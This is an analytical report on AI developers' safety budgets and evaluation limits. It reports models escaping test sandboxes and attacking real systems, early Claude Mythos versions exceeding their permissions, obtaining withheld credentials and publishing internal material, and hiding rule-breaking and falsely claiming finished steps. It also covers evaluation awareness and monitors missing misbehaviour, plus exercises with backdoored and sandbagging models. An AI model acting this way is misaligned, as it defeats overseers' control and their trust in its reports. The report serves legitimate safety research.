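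An outside partner had left the internet connection open by mistake, so Anthropic's models could get online without breaking out of the test environment. Anthropic said it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of that environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

A small sample can easily miss rare events. Anthropic eventually identified seven test runs in which its models had gained access to real systems. A random 1% sample of the transcripts would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of them. A 10% sample would have had only a 52% chance, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

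Anthropic first reported three incidents, which it found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts the first search had missed. That intrusion had gone unnoticed for about seven months, more than twice as long as the one in April.

In another gap at Anthropic, filters designed to stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models tried to escape sandboxes during internal testing.

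OpenAI and Anthropic often already had the missing protection elsewhere in the company. Their main weakness was therefore where they applied their methods, more than how they divided money among them. OpenAI would probably have reduced risk more by extending monitoring to cybersecurity tests than by further improving its monitoring of coding agents. This is easier to see now than before the incident, when the company believed the sandbox was sound.

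### Did earlier success cause the gaps?

Earlier clean results could have contributed to the thin protection around these tests, although neither company has said so and no published account shows it. Each test that ended without a known escape would have made the existing sandbox look adequate and given managers less reason to pay for monitoring as well.

This explanation also requires a cleaner record than OpenAI had. The Financial Times, as cited by The Stack, reported that the company had been warned about a possible breakaway hacking incident after earlier tests showed that models could escape their environments and attempt real damage. The May and June warnings came later. OpenAI may have underestimated these signs because nothing serious had yet happened, but staff may equally have been used to false alarms or reluctant to delay important tests.

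The evidence for speed as an explanation is more direct. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating or contained tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, and the company suspects that these flaws contributed to its models' behaviour in the incidents. By April it had also concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. According to OpenAI's report, the controls on its test environment reflected the company's understanding of the threat at the time. The models turned out to be capable of more than those controls could handle.

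Companies may leave workloads they consider less dangerous unmonitored because monitoring uses computing power and their supply is limited, but no company has given this as its reason. OpenAI's published estimate of the computing power needed is for its new monitoring system, and the older one may have used less.

Both companies had deliberately switched off some safeguards, which explains part of the gap. The tests were meant to measure how well the model could attack, and they could not do that if it refused. This is a good reason to remove filters that block the model's actions, but not to leave out monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts staff need not change the model's behaviour.

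One partner built all the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, which may be why those incidents were similar. But a shared contractor explains little about OpenAI's incident, which took place in an environment that OpenAI ran itself. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular as separate from its own. In the institute's tests, a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

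Cuts to safety staff are a poor explanation too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) lists several recent departures, including the company's head of safety systems. Losing these people could weaken later work, but models had already reached the internet without permission in May.

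The best-supported explanation is that the models improved faster than the companies updated their view of where the danger was. Past success may have slowed that change. To find out whether it did, an investigator would need records from before the incidents showing why managers decided not to monitor these tests.

### What moved before the incidents

Anthropic began transferring about 150 product engineers before it knew of any intrusion. As part of the same effort, some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return, and most had done so by early summer.

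Anthropic acted because it expected its models to attract well-resourced attackers and because its staff were using many more autonomous agents. This is evidence that a developer can move a lot of effort before a visible disaster. But the work concentrated on protecting the company's own systems and did not cover evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran.

Anthropic also froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month from April. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing the problems. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

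Anthropic then tried to measure the effect of this work, which companies rarely do for methods that prevent harm. It trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's production models did not misbehave to the same degree.

The experiment suggests that removing bad environments makes a large difference. It is weaker evidence for the value of further checking, because it compared production models with one trained on many known flaws. An engineer deciding whether to spend another month on checking would need to know how much harm the few remaining flaws could do.

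### What moved after the incidents

After July both companies put more effort into several methods at once, and both stopped some of their work until new protections were ready.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on internet access | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests, and checks before each test by outside partners |
| Monitoring | Required for all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Live software that blocks escape attempts, and later review of most internal use of agents |
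| Alignment training | More training on impossible tasks, long tasks and unauthorised instructions | Tighter rules for dismissing warnings about flawed training environments |
| Paused work | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | External cybersecurity tests, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |

Neither company gave staffing or spending for each row, so the table cannot show which method's resources grew most. Putting more into every method was sensible, because each had failed or been absent. It also makes any improvement hard to attribute to one method.

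OpenAI said that the work involved in the pauses significantly delayed its research. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Axios warned that nothing ensures OpenAI or Anthropic will allow enough time for safety before moving on.

Monitoring shows the clearest improvement. By October OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In the July incident, by contrast, the alert that led OpenAI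 to discover what the models had done came 11 days after they returned to the internet.

The September case shows why a second method is useful, since containment failed again and monitoring limited the consequences. But the case was simpler, and one incident can't establish how reliable the new system is.

Adding a monitor does not always add an independent layer of protection. When Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the recorded incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. The same error would have caused both the model's misbehaviour and the monitor's failure to catch it, so the two failures were correlated. A monitor that recorded only network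 connections would not have depended on the model's account of its actions.

OpenAI also reports progress on alignment. It built tests from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while OpenAI's newer model, Astra, never did. However, OpenAI designed the tests around a failure it already knew about, and it says future incidents may not resemble the July one. This is a reason to reserve some effort for failures that have not yet happened.

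Investigating incidents became a larger task for AI developers. Mother Jones cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails. On 16 September, OpenAI said it would investigate and report misalignment, and disclosed six cases. In November it announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. Business Standard reported the same month that developers were investing in internal tests throughout development instead of relying only on a final check before release.

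On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, where OpenAI's protections had been limited. Apollo planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly act against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this.

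In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give outsiders the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

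## AI evaluations that may not represent deployment, and the decisions based on them

In an AI evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and score what it does according to a rule. Developers use the scores to decide whether to release the model and what to work on next. If the tasks differ from real use, one safety method can score higher than another for reasons unrelated to how well either prevents harm.

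### From a score to a decision

Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. It also explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

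Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview shows how test results become decisions about catastrophic risk:

1. Testers run tasks on several versions of the model, saved at different points in training.
2. Specialists write up what the results show about the model's abilities, and colleagues comment.
3. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the findings change its assessment of risk.
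4. Anthropic publishes the conclusions in a system card, which describes one model, or in a risk report, which covers all its models and their safeguards.
5. The conclusions then inform who gets access, which safeguards the company applies and how it continues training.

Developers rarely base decisions on scores alone, partly because models reach the top scores on existing tests. Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each of the 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic took from Cybench, a public benchmark. The company concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough. As it ran out of tests with objective scores, Anthropic relied more on trends and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective".

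The testing organisation METR found the same problem in an earlier assessment, of Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic judged its abilities, and therefore the risk, mainly from a survey of 16 employees.

Judgements like these may be sound, but outsiders cannot easily check them. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers usually do not explain why their results show that a model is safe. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about a later model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed that the model had not crossed Anthropic's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it.

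Comparing a model's score with its predecessor's can also mislead. If a company gives the same 400 prompts to both models, and the old one produces eight harmful answers and the new one five, the failure rate has fallen by more than a third. But if the two models were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. A manager could easily be wrong to credit the latest training technique with the improvement.

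Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an evaluation like a scientific experiment, asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. Anthropic published enough about Mythos Preview to answer both questions in some detail.

### The Claude Mythos Preview assessment

Anthropic published its assessment on 7 April 2026. It did not release the model to the public, largely because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only.

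Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had trained by almost every measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often per task, but staff give it four times as many tasks and each failure does twice the harm, expected harm is four times as high even though every alignment score has improved.

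Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether Mythos Preview might do things inside the company that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as sabotaging safety research or corrupting future models' training data. Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to try this and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

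| Evidence | What Anthropic found | Limit it acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | No sign of coherent harmful goals | Weaker evidence than before, because the new model was much more capable |
| Monitoring of training | Some cheating and evasion of restrictions, but no coherent harmful goals | Some faults may leave no trace in training data |
| Tests of concealment | In one test, the model's success at secret side tasks while reasoning at length rose from about 0% to 3.8% | The tests did not closely match the dangerous tasks |
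| Alignment assessment | Occasional reckless ways around obstacles, but no coherent harmful goals | It may miss behaviour that seldom appears in the tests |
| Monitored use by staff | The most concerning behaviour in the early trial period | Ordinary work is less varied and less hostile than deliberate tests |

Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six routes to harm that Anthropic examined. It had been more confident in earlier models.

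The evidence from earlier models rests on repeated success. Anthropic reasoned that those models were too poor at concealment to hide a coherent harmful goal through months of heavy use, and that since no such goal had appeared, its training methods probably did not tend to produce one. This is better than counting releases without incident, because it explains why a failure would have been visible. But the argument weakens as models get better at concealment, and the tests suggested that Mythos Preview was somewhat better at it. Anthropic was right to give the argument less weight, although it gave no figures to show whether it had reduced the weight enough.

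A training mistake may also have weakened the evidence. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, the software that assigned rewards had access to the model's private reasoning. The model might have learned to write reasoning that earned rewards, which would make that reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Monitors and alignment tests both draw on this reasoning, so the mistake could have made both less reliable. Anthropic did not know whether the mistake had a significant effect.

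### What the 24-hour review missed

With earlier models, Anthropic's staff could use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The company was more cautious with Mythos Preview, keeping the first usable version out of coding tools that act on their own and giving a team of specialists 24 hours to look for serious misalignment.

The team ran about a dozen kinds of test at the same time. It replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, ran an automated audit, and tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that define it). The model refused. The team found that the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, but saw no evidence of coherent harmful goals. Research leaders approved wider internal use, which began on 24 February.

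Staff later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it shut down similar jobs for every user. Another version published internal technical material on a public website against its user's wishes. Some versions obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld from them.

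Anthropic said that the 24-hour review had not caught the most concerning behaviour, and gave several reasons:

- The automated auditor could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions.
- Many of the worst behaviours were rare, so finding them required a large number of sessions.
- Limiting access to a small group also limited the variety of tasks.
- The short deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures.

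In a few cases, an early version of the model broke a rule and then tried to hide it. One version found the exact answer to a question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Such concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, Anthropic's full automated audit had 2,300 sessions. At a rate of one in 100,000, an audit of that size would have had about a 2% chance of including at least one case, even if every session had closely resembled real use.

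The review's clean result led Anthropic to lift a containment restriction on the model. The company hasn't said that the result also made it less willing to fund other methods. Monitoring of internal use was already running, and it caught several of the most dangerous actions, which the review had missed. The case gives no evidence that the review's apparent success reduced funding for monitoring.

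Anthropic responded mainly with more alignment training. It added training tasks that penalised the model for gaining permissions it should not have, damaging other work to get round an obstacle, or doing more than its user had asked. It also added tests of these behaviours and planned rehearsals before future reviews, with more tests inside the tools staff use.

To avoid training the model merely to pass its tests, the company does not train directly against its audits and monitors, so good results on them are still informative. When an audit or monitor finds a serious problem, staff build a small separate test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. The training material for the fix differs from both the new test and the original audit or monitor.

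The serious incidents became much rarer in later versions, and Anthropic saw no severe cases in the final one. This is better evidence for the new training than a higher audit score would be, because the improvement appeared in real work that the training had not imitated. However, the comparison wasn't controlled, and staff may have used the later versions differently, especially once they knew about the incidents.

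### How tests differ from use

The table lists four ways in which tests differ from deployment. Its second and third columns are inferences, because no developer has said that such a difference led it to cut a particular method.

| Difference | Method that may get too much credit | Method that may lose effort | What developers have said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts instead of long conversations | Training the model to refuse | Monitoring whole conversations | Anthropic: these tests can miss risks that build up gradually |
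| Refusal rates instead of harm | Refusal training and blocking filters | Training the model to help safely | Anthropic: refusing to help can itself be a failure |
| Simulated tools instead of real ones | Alignment training | Containment and monitoring of agents | Anthropic: its audits struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers |
| Tests that the model recognises | Usually alignment training | Containment and monitoring | OpenAI: recognition can make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is |

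#### Single prompts

Many tests send a model one request and score its answer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic as warning that people often obtain harmful information by "gradual escalation". A model that handles the first message well may therefore give a harmful answer later in the conversation.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to a user's first message, and the chance doubles with each further message. Over five messages, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 28%. If a monitor stopped half of these conversations before the harmful answer, it would reduce the failure rate by 14 percentage points. In a test of single prompts, it would reduce the rate by only half a point, so a manager relying on that test would have little reason to pay for it.

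Single prompts are still useful because they take few resources and are easy to repeat on each new model. A developer would be right to concentrate on them if most harmful requests came in one message. It can check this by looking at how misuse happens in practice.

#### Refusal rates

The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is easy to count but can be a poor measure of harm. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly without directing anyone to help. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants models to answer legitimate questions about biology and cybersecurity but leave out practical details that could help someone do harm.

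Suppose a filter blocks 99 of 100 dangerous biology questions but also 40 of 100 harmless ones, while a training technique makes the model refuse 97 of the dangerous questions and two of the harmless ones. The filter scores higher on a test that counts only refusals of dangerous questions. But if scientists stop using the filtered model because it blocks so much of their work, the filter may prevent less harm than its score suggests, and will also slow useful research.

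Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals, and checking AI graders against human experts. Otherwise, a grader that treats every polite refusal as safe could count unnecessary refusals as successes for refusal training.

#### Simulated tools

In Anthropic's automated audit, one model acts as an investigator and invents situations for the model under test. The investigator may also have to invent the computer's output for each command, which gets harder to do convincingly as a session gets longer. Anthropic said its regular audits therefore gave it no clear sense of how serious Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour could be.

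Anthropic has since given the investigator real tools on isolated computers. Some sessions include copies of the company's own code or begin with real work by users. Anthropic expected this to make important tests more realistic but had not measured by how much.

Giving models realistic tools also makes testing more dangerous. After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations with internet access and added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed it. A developer may therefore have to spend part of its testing budget on containment and monitoring before it can run the more representative tests it most needs.

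#### Evaluation awareness

Interpretability tools suggested that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably full understanding of the model's behaviour.

Which tests a model recognises matters more than the overall share it recognises. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises but misbehaves in 2% of other cases. If it recognises a random 29% of tests, the measured rate falls only to 1.4%. But tests that offer a chance to do serious harm may be the least believable. If the model recognises 90% of those, the measured rate of serious misbehaviour will be only a tenth of the true rate.

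Anthropic tried to measure how test awareness affected the model's behaviour by suppressing the model's internal signals of that awareness and repeating some tests. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic did not use this technique in its most realistic tests and had no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose behaviour the model hides during tests. The company relied more on monitored internal use, where the model was doing real work.

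A 2025 experiment shows how a model's awareness that it is being tested can make alignment training look more effective than it is. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained the o3 model to consider rules against secret misconduct before acting. The rate of covert misconduct in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were in a test, and the researchers showed that this recognition reduced misconduct, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

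Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often metagame, meaning they reason about how a test works instead of just doing the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks that models' beliefs about a test's purpose partly explain the gap. For example, a model might ignore a warning if it thinks the test is to get past it.

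In that case the tests would understate the benefit of alignment training. OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. They were less useful for estimating how often a model would misbehave, which a manager needs to know when deciding how much monitoring to fund.

Awareness now appears to be common in Anthropic's newer models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of audit transcripts in which it appeared to influence a choice the model made:

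| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which counted transcripts where the model considered the possibility of a test. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how awareness of being tested changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even establish whether it makes the model behave better or worse. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much to discount the audit's results. Repeating the tests with awareness suppressed would therefore be more useful than measuring the 43% more precisely.

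OpenAI expects the problem to return with each generation of models, because a test that seems realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. A developer therefore has to keep improving its tests to keep them as informative as before. If it spends the same amount on testing each year, its tests may become less informative even as its models' scores continue to improve.

### Do good results now predict good results later?

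Even perfect tests of today's models would not show whether the same methods will work on much more capable ones. Researchers who agree that current models are fairly well aligned disagree about whether the methods will work on those later models.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues from experience with language models that developers are already largely succeeding at making models try to do what people intend. If this continues, further alignment research would reduce risk only a little, and effort would do more good elsewhere, perhaps in preventing people from misusing models.

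Developers could extend current success by having each well-aligned model help align its successor. If each step has a 95% chance of working, the chance that ten in a row all work is about 60%. If developers find and repair four failures out of five, that chance rises to about 90%. But the checks may become less reliable with each step. A model with a hidden fault might overlook the same fault in its successor, and as models become more capable, people will find it harder to check the models' work themselves.

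In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, assumes less optimistically that developers may fail to align an early human-level AI at the first attempt. He therefore proposes that they set up many largely independent checks, which he compares to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. If a check finds misalignment, the developers return to an earlier point in training and try again.

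This plan works only if the checks can detect most of the faults that matter. Each row of the table below uses invented figures to show the possible results of one training attempt. Developers repeat the attempt until a model passes every check.

| Type of model | Sound | Flawed, and the checks detect it | Flawed, and the checks miss it | Share of passing models that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
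| Current | 50% | 45% | 5% | 9% |
| More capable | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50% |

Repeating the training does not change the last column, because it removes only the faults that the checks detect. Success with current models shows that the plan can work when detection is good. To extend the plan to stronger models, developers need evidence that detection will improve at least as fast as the models' ability to hide faults.

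The Mythos Preview case gives this plan some support. Monitored use revealed behaviour that the first review had missed, and Anthropic changed its training in response. But this happened only after staff had begun to use the model widely. If a system could cause irreversible harm, a developer might not get the chance to learn this way. Anthropic's audit also missed one model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, although monitoring detected it.

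Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, argued for more concern in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, but developers have not yet faced the hard cases. One is supervising systems whose work people cannot judge. Another is training systems on very long tasks, which might reward them for gaining power. Good results with models that people can still supervise provide little evidence about either case.

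Hubinger is right that current results leave these conditions untested, but that does not establish that the methods will fail there. His concerns would be easier to assess if they were stated as predictions that researchers can test now. For example, researchers could check whether models behave worse after training on longer tasks, or whether weak supervisors miss more faults as the gap in ability between them and the models grows.

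The Mythos Preview case supports only part of his view. It is good evidence that tests can fail to keep up with how a model is used, because greater ability led staff to use the model in new ways, which exposed behaviour that tests had not shown. But Anthropic believes that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by improper means, and found no separate harmful goal, so the case is much weaker evidence that training on long tasks produces a desire for power.

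Anthropic's statements in 2026 fall between these positions. In April, Anthropic wrote that without further progress, its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by significantly more advanced systems. In the risk update published the same day, it saw no fundamental barrier to keeping risks low at current and near-future capability levels, but said that safety work would have to speed up. Three days later, it clarified that this assessment applied to failures like those it had already found in Mythos Preview, not to all future alignment risks. The limit matters because developers can design training and tests for known failures.

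Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still uses experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that widespread, severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include sudden changes in models' abilities and tendencies as they grow larger, and the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covers events only up to 15 July, and he thinks a month's delay is now quite long.

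A developer can set a budget without settling this dispute. Suppose another unit of effort on current alignment methods removes 3 points of risk if those methods continue to work on stronger models, and none if they fail. A unit of research on the hard cases removes 1 point if current methods continue to work, and 10 if they fail. The research is then the better choice unless the developer is more than 83% confident that current methods will continue to work.

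The answer changes if nobody knows how to make progress on the hard cases. If the research would remove only 1 point either way, current methods are the better choice for anyone who gives them more than a one in three chance of continuing to work. So the decision depends on both how likely the hard cases are to arise and how tractable they are, and good test results for current models provide little information about either.

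## Rules for dividing effort when past results may mislead

A manager who distrusts past successes can use five rules to make the budget depend less on them. The manager can plant known faults to measure how well each method finds them, reserve some effort for unproven methods, use a formula that favours methods with little use so far, decide in advance which changes will reopen the allocation, and pay people with no stake in the favoured method to test it. Researchers have measured fault planting far more thoroughly than the other four rules, which are supported mainly by business studies, mathematics and a few safety programmes.

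### Planting known faults

An organisation that plants faults knows how many it planted, so it can count how many of them each method misses. Someone outside the testing team hides the faults, and the testers then apply each method separately. The organisation should record which faults each method catches, because totals do not show whether two methods catch the same ones.

Software engineers use mutation testing to find gaps in their tests. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as deleting a statement, and engineers check whether any existing test fails. If the altered program, called a mutant, passes every test, the tests have a gap. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google builds mutation testing into its review of new code. To limit the work involved, the system creates at most one mutant per line and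 shows reviewers no more than seven per file.

Petrović and colleagues then examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed. For 70% of them, the system would have shown a surviving mutant when the bug entered the code, and the test later added with the fix would have caught that mutant. A developer who had written a test for the mutant might therefore have caught the bug.

The researchers also examined 50 of the bugs that mutants would not have revealed. Stronger or additional kinds of mutant might have helped reveal 27 of them, but the other 23 did not correspond to any obvious kind of mutant. Some of these were errors in a program's configuration or specification. Mutation testing can show whether tests would detect a badly implemented algorithm, but not whether the programmers chose the right algorithm.

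AI researchers plant faults by training a model to misbehave and asking others to identify the misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score highly with a reward model, the AI system that scores answers during training. They taught it about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it includes chocolate, and trained it to hide its objective.

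Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. One researcher on the best-performing team used sparse autoencoders to find the crucial data in 90 minutes.

That may not justify spending more on interpretability, because Anthropic later found that a simple search of the training data for text about unintended AI behaviour located the same documents. The autoencoders did have an advantage when the starting point was an odd recipe, because they linked it to the reward model's flaws and the search did not. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance because there were only four teams.

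In a later, larger exercise, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator different tools for finding the behaviours. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue.

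When the investigator also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. But it found models' habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using conversation alone. A manager who ranked tools by overall success rate would drop Petri and lose this advantage. For the same reason, a weak second method can be worth more than repeating a strong one.

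### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planted faults are a good guide to dividing a budget only if methods perform similarly on them and on real faults. In software, the evidence is mixed. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just et al., 2014) reports that tests which catch more automatically generated faults, or mutants, also tend to catch more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests run. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones.

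Luo, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants*, compared eight techniques for deciding which tests to run first, using 357 real faults from five programs. Results on mutants, which are copies of a program with small artificial faults, overstated performance by about 20% on average. Removing trivial and redundant mutants nearly eliminated that error, but the technique that did best on mutants still might not do best on real faults. An organisation could therefore estimate the average performance of its methods accurately and still fund a less effective one.

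The problem is worse for AI because the way researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. In the exercise by Sheshadri and colleagues, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The rate was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse. A company that tested its tools only on the easy models could spend heavily on tools that add almost nothing in harder cases.

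In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same harmless habits in small models in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that all versions of a model showed the habit about equally often, yet some were much easier to interpret than others. One tool identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating those models' answers. Habits were also often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into a normal stage of training. Real faults probably arise in ways more like this, so many published exercises may make detection look easier than it is.

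Some planted faults may instead make detection look too hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. They re-examined 19 of the models from the previous study and found that one interpretability tool tended to recover the planted behaviour better from models that had kept more of their original abilities. An organisation cannot correct for an error without knowing its direction, so it should plant each fault in several ways.

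A test of auditing methods should include sound models as well as flawed ones, because otherwise a method that flags every model will get a perfect score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained some models to hide their abilities and gave others harmless but suspicious habits. The testers could not reliably tell the two groups apart, even after 240 person-hours on five models. Anthropic has also tried a light version of its pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two ordinary ones.

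Planted faults are best for finding blind spots. If a favoured method misses a whole class of them, the organisation has good reason to fund another method. But if the favoured method catches 60% of the planted faults and a rival catches 50%, the difference may only reflect how the faults were planted.

### A reserve for unproven methods

A fixed reserve protects new methods from having to compete every year with an established one. The organisation sets aside a share of its people, computing and money only for methods outside its current doctrine. At each review, managers can replace one unproven method with another, but they cannot move the reserved resources back to the established method.

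The best-known evidence for separate exploratory units is a 2004 study by Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman of 35 attempts by businesses to develop breakthrough products or services. Fifteen of these were run in units with their own staff and processes, whose leaders reported to the same senior managers as the established business. More than 90% of those 15 met their goals. About a quarter of the projects run inside existing departments succeeded, and none of those run by cross-functional or unsupported teams did.

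These figures probably overstate the benefit of separation, because companies may have set up separate units for the projects they believed in most. Commercial success is also easier to recognise than prevented harm, so a separate safety unit could work for years without anyone knowing whether it had reduced risk.

Managers also need to protect the reserve when results are bad. *Counteracting the success trap in publicly owned corporations* (Walrave, van Oorschot and Romme) describes how a board can react to falling profits by demanding more of what used to work, just when the company's environment has changed and it most needs alternatives. A safety organisation may do the same after an accident if it moves everyone to repairing the method that failed.

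But exploring more, and earlier, is not always better. Walrave and colleagues argue that heavy exploration in stable conditions can lower profits enough that the board stops it. Their example is Philips, which expected to sell its first high-definition televisions in early 1994. The company could make the sets, but suitable cameras and transmission standards did not yet exist, and such televisions became mainstream only in 2006. They suggest that a board might cap spending on exploration when conditions are stable.

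A safety reserve set aside for alternatives to the favoured method can fail if it funds a method that depends on tools nobody has built. It can also fail unnoticed if staff relabel a variation on the favoured method as something new. Managers can guard against this relabelling by asking which failure mode a proposed method covers that the favoured one does not.

### Bandit rules

A reserve guarantees some exploration but does not determine which methods to try. Bandit rules, designed for the gambler with several slot machines, do this by giving extra credit to methods with few results. In a widely used version, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published in 2002, the next trial goes to the method i with the highest value of

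x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ).

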